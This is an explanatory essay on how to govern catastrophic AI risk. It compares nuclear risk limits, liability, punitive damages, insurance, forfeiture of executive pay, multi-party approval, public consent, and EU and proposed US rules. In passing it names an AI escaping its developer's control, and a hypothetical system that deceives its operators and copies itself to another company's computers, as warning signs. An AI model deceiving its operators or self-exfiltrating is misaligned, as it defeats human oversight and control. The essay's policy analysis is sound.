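People can also adjust their standards to suit the estimate. A board that would have rejected a 1% risk last year may find reasons to accept it once the model is ready and a rival is about to launch. Regulators of dangerous industries try to prevent this by setting a numerical limit before anyone estimates the risk of a particular project.

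The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took years to agree on one. Until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of a reactor, and officials approved plants without stating how much risk remained. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, two inquiries told the commission to explain what it considered safe enough. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the workshops, drafts and two-year trial that followed. In August 1986 the commission adopted two numerical objectives:

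- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The commission chose 0.1% so that people would have no special reason to worry about living near a plant. The objectives were never binding regulations, but the NRC later acknowledged that they influenced its decisions, including decisions about when to require existing plants to add safety features.

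Americans have a roughly 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. The limit for someone living near the plant is a thousandth of that, or 5 in 10 million a year. A 1% yearly risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is 20,000 times that limit. To meet the limit, an AI company would have to show that the risk over a decade was below 1 in 200,000.

Other reasonable standards give less dramatic results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, a common rule requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. One could also apply the American 0.1% to all causes of death instead of accidents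 alone, using the life table for a 45-year-old.

| Limit on one person's risk of death | Per year | Over ten years | A 1% yearly risk exceeds it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear goal for prompt deaths | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 20,000 times |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times |
| 0.1% of a 45-year-old's risk from all causes | 4 in a million | 1 in 26,000 | 2,600 times |
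| UK nuclear, unacceptable above this | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times |

Even the most lenient limit in the table would rule out the level of risk that several AI leaders say they think AI poses. But a nuclear plant's neighbours get only electricity from it, which could come from somewhere else, and Koessler and colleagues note that larger benefits can justify a looser limit. In Jones's model, a selfish person should accept a risk far above 1% if AI would halve their yearly chance of dying. The comparison therefore shows that AI companies may be running risks that no nuclear regulator would allow, but not that everyone would refuse those risks. Still, people who would refuse them can't move away from AI as they could from a power station.

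### When all the deaths come together

The American goal limits an individual's risk, regardless of how many others share it. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant that just meets the limit for prompt deaths. On average, one of them would die in a reactor accident every 2,000 years. Applied to AI, the same limit would also allow a 1 in 2 million chance each year that all eight billion people die, which averages 4,000 deaths a year.

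In 1985 the commission's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that the cancer objective was a limit on individual risk, because it did not depend on the number of people affected. In 1980 the committee had proposed giving extra weight to accidents that killed many people quickly, with a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2. Used as an exponent, this would make one accident with 1,000 deaths count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths, and extinction count almost 100 times as much as eight billion separate deaths. Scope insensitivity has the opposite effect, giving large death tolls less weight than simple counting would. The commission left the extra weight out of its final objectives.

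Regulators elsewhere limit the chance of many deaths at once, but their limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. If the loosest of these limits were tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year, and nobody could show that an AI system met it.

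A more practical approach is to limit the chance of the event that leads to the deaths. The NRC also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation, wherever the reactor was. An AI rule might likewise limit the chance that a system escapes its developer's control, whether or not anyone then dies. Escapes would happen more often than extinction, so people could learn something about their probability before it was too late.

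### Three kinds of limit for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish thresholds for computing power, capabilities and risk. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A capability threshold tracks danger more closely, because it requires extra safeguards once a model can do something specific, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold directly sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm.

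"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows a model to raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people by at most 1 in 100,000. If analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt such an attack, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in a million. Experts then judge how much biological skill a model would need to exceed that limit, and the company must have stronger safeguards ready before its models reach that level. Without a risk threshold to work from, a company might set a strict capability threshold for biology and a loose one for cyberattacks without noticing.

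At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by what a model can do instead of by the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds by June 2024, but that no company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no common number and asks companies to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. California's law sets no limit either.

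Companies can also evade a numerical limit if it applies to each risk separately. The 24 AI risks that Saeri and colleagues studied could each be just within such a limit while their total was up to 24 times as high. American rocket regulators used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Another loophole is for a company to count only the risk it adds to what competitors' systems will cause anyway. Every company can then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

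Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to argue that a high risk is acceptable, so the strongest temptation is to report a low one. NASA managers' reassuring estimate of the space shuttle's risk would have met a limit that their engineers' estimate far exceeded. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate the probability of each step towards a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that nobody can easily skew the overall estimate. However, if there are five steps and each assessor gives half the true probability, the overall estimate will be 32 times too low. Regulators would still need to check the estimates, perhaps through audits or as a condition of a licence.

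### Odds that nobody can measure

The main objection is that nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to compare it with a limit. Nuclear engineers can test pumps and valves and calculate how often several will fail together, but AI researchers have few past incidents to learn from and a poor understanding of why their systems fail. Koessler and colleagues largely accept the objection, and conclude that risk estimates should for now inform decisions about releases but not settle them.

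Expert opinion is a poor substitute for measurement. The specialists polled by Saeri and colleagues saw one another's numbers and reasons between rounds, yet after three rounds they still disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35%, for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

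Much of that gap may come from definitions. One of the tournaments counted only events that killed 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of $100 billion even if nobody died. They raised that figure from a planned $10 billion after a trial run, because some of the harms already cost more than $10 billion each year. They also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Officials can't sensibly compare a probability of "catastrophe" with anything else unless it comes with a death toll and a date.

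Officials can sometimes reach a conclusion even when experts disagree. The NRC chose to compare the average estimate with its objectives and to examine the uncertainty separately. Suppose an official is 99% sure that the experts who see no danger from AI are right, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the right ones are those who predict a 10% risk of extinction within ten years. The average is 0.1%, which is 200 times the American nuclear limit for a decade. It would fall below that limit only if the official were more than 99.99% sure that the pessimists were wrong.

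This argument is a little too broad, because it would apply to almost any AI model that alarmed a few credible experts. A limit that every model fails can't help a board choose between them. Differences between estimates are more useful for that choice than their level. The experts in the Delphi study expected less severe harm from all 24 risks if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, and their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. They may have had different precautions in mind, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But people who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 20% could still agree on which of two safeguards would reduce it more.

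Estimates can also depend on whom a person has just heard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone, then answered a moderator's counterarguments and the audience's questions for about 45 minutes. Before and after the event, people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

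Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none a lower one, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. Their confidence also rose the most. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher probability, and two gave a lower one. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and Soares is a co-author of both the book and the survey report, so the results may not apply to other speakers or audiences. The newcomers' answers may also have become more accurate, since a good argument should change the minds of people who haven't heard it.

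A minister who has just taken charge of AI policy is more like the newcomers than the experts. If an hour with one persuasive speaker can move them by 12 points, an hour with a speaker who holds the opposite view, such as Jensen Huang, might move them as far the other way. Officials could write down their own estimate before any briefing and hear from people who disagree before revising it. Their staff would then at least know how much the briefings had changed the estimate.

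## Rules on who decides and who bears the loss

A company head may fully understand a briefing and still gain by taking the risk. If the main problem is that nearly all the harm falls on other people, a remedy has to change what the head gains or loses, or give the decision to someone else.

To compare the remedies, suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a project that would raise its value by 1%. Its head owns 2% of the shares and would gain $200 million. The project adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance that AI kills everyone, which the head, who is very rich, counts as a personal loss of $10 million. It also brings a 2% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 strangers. With no rules, the head's net gain is $190 million.

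### What a court can take

Liability law makes people pay for the harm they cause, but they can't pay more than they own. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. The accident would cost that person no more than one that did $30,000 of damage. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

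Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once damages exceed everything a company has, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets any worse. If each life is valued at $10 million, an AI accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage, ten times the value of a $1 trillion company, and an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

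Liability works better for the accident that kills 1,000 people, because the company could pay the $10 billion it would owe. But a 2% chance of owing that much is an expected loss of $200 million, and the company's head bears only $4 million of that.

Shavell finds the problem less severe when companies are liable only for negligence. A company that takes proper care then owes nothing, so taking care can be worth the expense even if the company couldn't pay for the whole accident. But the court has to know what proper care is, and nobody has established that for the most advanced AI.

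### Punitive damages for a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore wants courts to charge companies for the risk of such a disaster before one happens. When a smaller accident reveals that a company was running that risk, courts could impose punitive damages on top of compensation. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

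The extinction risk added by the project amounts to an expected loss of $80 trillion to the world. If damages can be collected only after an accident that has a 2% probability, the award would have to be $80 trillion ÷ 0.02, or $4 quadrillion. That is 4,000 times what the company is worth, so this rule also faces Shavell's problem that the company can't pay for the harm it risks.

However, an award doesn't have to cover the full harm to change the head's mind. If damages from the accident bankrupted the company, the head would lose $20 billion in shares. A 2% chance of that is an expected loss of $400 million, twice what the project would earn them. If the chance were below about 1%, the expected loss would be smaller than the gain, and the threat would no longer deter them.

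American courts might not allow such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the punitive award were nine times the compensation, the company would owe $100 billion in total, and the head's expected loss would be $40 million.

Companies might also learn to prevent the accidents that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe itself less likely. Weil accepts this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says the size of the award should depend heavily on how closely preventing the accident is linked to preventing the catastrophe. A chatbot that recommends a fatal dose of medicine may reveal little about the risk of losing control of AI, while a system that deceives its operators and copies itself to another company's computers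 reveals much more, even if it does less damage. Some dangers may give no warning, and Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability handles those badly.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues against three scholars who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Liability would make companies, which know their systems best, find the cheapest precautions themselves. But the three scholars seem to be right about extinction, because a court can act only if a smaller accident comes first.

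### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

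For the trillion-dollar company, a fair premium for the accident would be $200 million, the same as its expected damages without insurance. Compulsory insurance would be harder on a start-up worth $5 billion. Its expected loss from a 2% chance of bankruptcy is only $100 million, but it would have to pay the $200 million premium for the same project, whether or not an accident happened.

Insurance can also make a company less careful. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of coverage. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its staff, good training doesn't lower the premium, and the utility no longer risks its own $200 million. An insurer could check whether an AI company guards its computers, but would find it much harder to tell whether a model will obey its operators.

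Governments could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they build dangerous systems. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that this may exclude firms that ought to be allowed to operate. In AI, the requirement would also protect the largest companies from competition.

None of this puts a price on the risk of extinction. An insurer could cover that risk for almost nothing, since it would never have to pay a claim.

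### Pay that executives can lose

Bankers had a similar incentive before the financial crisis of 2008. Suppose a bank has $10 from its shareholders and $90 from depositors, and considers a bet with an even chance of gaining $20 or losing $30. The bet loses $5 on average. But the shareholders either gain $20 or lose only their $10, so they gain $5 on average. An executive paid in shares will therefore want to make the bet.

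Bebchuk and Spamann (2010), in *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, identified this as a separate problem from bankers' focus on short-term results. Their proposal, which Bebchuk explained in the *Taipei Times* (2010), would tie bankers' pay to what happens to bondholders, depositors and the government that guarantees deposits, as well as shareholders.

Paying executives early clearly weakened the penalty for failure, though delaying their pay would not have been enough on its own. *The Wages of Failure* estimates that between 2000 and 2008, top executives took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman Brothers. They kept the bonuses when the firms collapsed. This shows that their pay could have encouraged too much risk, but not that it caused the collapses.

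No security loses value when AI kills strangers, so an AI company can't copy the bankers' scheme exactly. It could instead hold back executives' shares for ten years and cancel them if there is a serious accident. If the company's head could lose only the $200 million that the project earned, their expected loss would be $4 million. If they could lose their entire holding, it would be about $400 million, the same as if the company went bankrupt, but without the harm bankruptcy would do to customers and staff.

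| Rule, applied alone | Expected cost to the head | Head's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $190 million |
| Compensation for the accident | $4 million | $186 million |
| Compulsory insurance for that compensation | $4 million | $186 million |
| Compensation plus punitive damages of nine times as much | $40 million | $150 million |
| Damages that bankrupt the company | $400 million | −$210 million |
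| Head forfeits the project's gain after an accident | $4 million | $186 million |
| Head forfeits all their shares after an accident | $400 million | −$210 million |

Forfeiture, in the last row, looks like the most practical way to deter a rich founder because it doesn't need an enormous court award. It would work only if the law fixed the payment dates. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Nature of Executive Retirement Pay* reports that the median American executive receives all their retirement pay within three years of leaving, and that executives tend to get it faster when their firm becomes riskier. Forfeiture would also do little to deter a leader who wants influence or a longer life rather than money.

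### Taking the decision away from people who gain

A regulator who must approve a project before it starts can act before an accident happens, whether or not the company could pay for the harm. Shavell notes that such regulation is only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and that a company which follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) discusses a proposal to give this job to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. It says the requirement would have force only if the agency had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release. It adds that with only about five leading companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

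The regulator's incentives are also flawed, but in a different way from the company head's. A regulator who owns no shares gains nothing from the $10 billion, but has the same tiny private stake in everyone's survival as anybody else. Their career may suffer if they approve a system that causes a visible accident, but hardly at all if they block one that would have saved lives. That should make them too cautious about ordinary accidents. It gives them little extra reason to worry about extinction, because losing their career would add little to the loss of their life.

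Independent directors can remove some of the conflict of interest inside a company, but they need the power to enforce their decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose independent directors had no stake in the company, dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. A director's veto is weak if employees with valuable shares can overturn it, so making the company's licence depend on the board's consent would be safer than requiring that consent alone.

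### How many people should have to agree

The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning people acts for everyone, remains even without a profit motive. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, conclude that such people should defer to the group instead of following their own judgement. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

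A rule can apply the principle by requiring several approvals. For example, five assessors might judge a launch independently, each with a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a dangerous launch goes ahead | Chance that a safe launch is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Today any one company can launch, as in the first row. Requiring everyone's approval has the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic assessor then decides. Requiring approval from four of the five assessors seems reasonable for a system that might kill everyone, since a company can apply again after a wrong refusal. But if all five rely on the same flawed test, they may all be wrong together, and the chance of a dangerous launch stays near 10% whatever the rule. The assessors should therefore use different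 methods, and they shouldn't be rival companies, which would gain from blocking one another.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. People who defied a consensus have sometimes been right, and Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic was a unilateral act. But this is a better argument against requiring permission to criticise a project than against requiring permission to start one. A mistaken warning can do harm, but people can usually answer it afterwards.

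### Häggström's argument from consent

All these rules leave the decision to a small group. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that companies have no right to take the risk without the public's agreement. He imagines that you are in a taxi with two members of your family when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and AI companies, unlike the driver, have not asked the people they put at risk.

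Häggström compares the driver with Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, his example at the time of writing, and sees three differences. In Altman's case, nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and he has asked hardly any of the people he may be endangering. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman more reason than the driver to hold back.

He asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. This wouldn't be informed consent in the medical sense, because nobody could opt out. But he does not conclude that every person must consent, which would give each of eight billion people a veto and stop almost any large project. He adds that AI would need collective consent even if it were safe, because it would transform work and society.

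The taxi example makes refusal look more obvious than it is for AI. Saving five minutes is worth almost nothing, but a dying passenger might accept a 1% risk to reach a hospital across the bridge. In Jones's model, people who expect AI to halve their chance of dying each year should accept much more than 1%. This weakens the claim that the public would refuse, but somebody should still ask them, because people who disagree about AI's benefits would share the same risk.

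Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the premise that it is wrong to endanger people without their consent, because anyone who drives to work might run somebody over and anyone who talks to a friend might pass on the flu. Häggström partly agrees and says he would not object to a catastrophe risk of 1 in 10^30. But driving is a poor counterexample, because elected governments license drivers, set speed limits and usually require insurance. The public has collectively agreed to the risk of driving on those conditions, and it has no comparable agreement with AI companies.

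The weakest premise is that an election could provide the consent. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so most of the people at risk couldn't vote in a US election. Even if the whole world voted, it would be unclear whether 51% may risk the lives of the other 49%. Seriously ill people might reply that nobody asked them to consent to a pause either. An election would therefore make the decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't mean that everyone had consented. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll which found that American voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. That is evidence of what they would say if asked, though a poll doesn't give people time to study the question.

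Voters would also need to know how many launches they were approving. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who put his own risk cutoff, or "Faust parameter", at 2%. If every launch carried that risk, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th. Consent should therefore cover the total risk from all companies over a period, rather than the risk from one product.

### Rules in force and proposed in December 2026

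Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The highest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. If the company in the example had a turnover of $50 billion, it would pay at most $1.5 billion, of which the head's share would be $30 million. Even if the fine were certain, the head would still gain $160 million overall. Losing access to European customers could cost the company far more, so the power to restrict sales is probably the better deterrent.

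The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. Auditors may catch a risk estimate that is far too low, like the one NASA's managers made, but the companies choose the auditors, and the commitments do not reduce what companies gain by going ahead. Two weeks before the Accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups warned in a letter to the Senate that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow.

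Members of Congress have since put forward three stronger proposals, none of which is law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Rule | Status | Main provisions | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force | inspections, fines, limits on sale | harm to others costs the company too little |
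| White House Accord | voluntary | safety teams and outside auditors | companies may deceive themselves about the risk |
| FRONTIER Act | proposed | independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | companies judge their own safety |
| MONITOR Act | proposed | approval before release, with independent evaluation | one company can launch for everyone |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability, limits on the pace of development | all of the above, and the race between companies |

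SAFE AI goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, since a system could escape control before its release. SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, though Shavell's problem would still limit what victims of a very large accident could recover. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow, and a limit that binds every American company would give the heads of those companies the joint slowdown that several of them have requested.

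In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. These powers would apply almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Paul Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive before then.

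None of the three would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft in September would have, but it would also have let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies are trying to influence the choice. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Anthropic circulated its own draft to lawmakers. Hashim judges it much weaker than FRONTIER and says it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Anthropic may sincerely prefer lighter rules, but a company that helps write the conditions for its own approval regains some control over the decision.

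### Biased officials, lost cures and foreign rivals

Requiring outside approval would give more power to officials, who respond as weakly to the size of a benefit as the public does. But their review can help even if they are as biased as executives. If a company head and an official each have a 50% chance of approving a dangerous launch, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve it is 25%. Their review helps much less if officials rely on the company's own tests, or want their country to win a race as badly as the company head wants to beat a rival.

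Frightened officials could also do harm, as German officials did when they closed the country's nuclear reactors and it burned more coal. Letting a regulator block one model at a time carries less of this risk than banning a whole technology. Congress could reduce the risk further by making each blocking order expire after a few months unless the regulator renews it and explains what people will use instead.

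People could die during a delay whom AI medicine would have saved. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would halve the death rate, postponing it by a year would lead to about 30 million more deaths. A year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 0.4 percentage points. For the project in the example, with its 1 in 1,000 risk, a delay that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about three months. This is a serious objection to slow approvals of fairly safe systems, but a much weaker one to a delay that cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, which on the same count would be worth waiting 13 years for. Refusing one model also needn't delay medicine for as long as it delays the model, since researchers could keep using existing ones.

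Rivals abroad may not follow the same rules. European law applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, but an American limit on development would not bind a laboratory in China. If the American companies are ahead, they could accept a delay shorter than their lead and still be first. A longer delay might only change who takes the risk. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do. That is probably true, but they could still underestimate the danger or hope that others will make the sacrifices needed to avoid it.

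Governments have a much stronger selfish reason than company heads to make an agreement, because even a government that cared only about its own citizens would count all of their lives rather than one person's.
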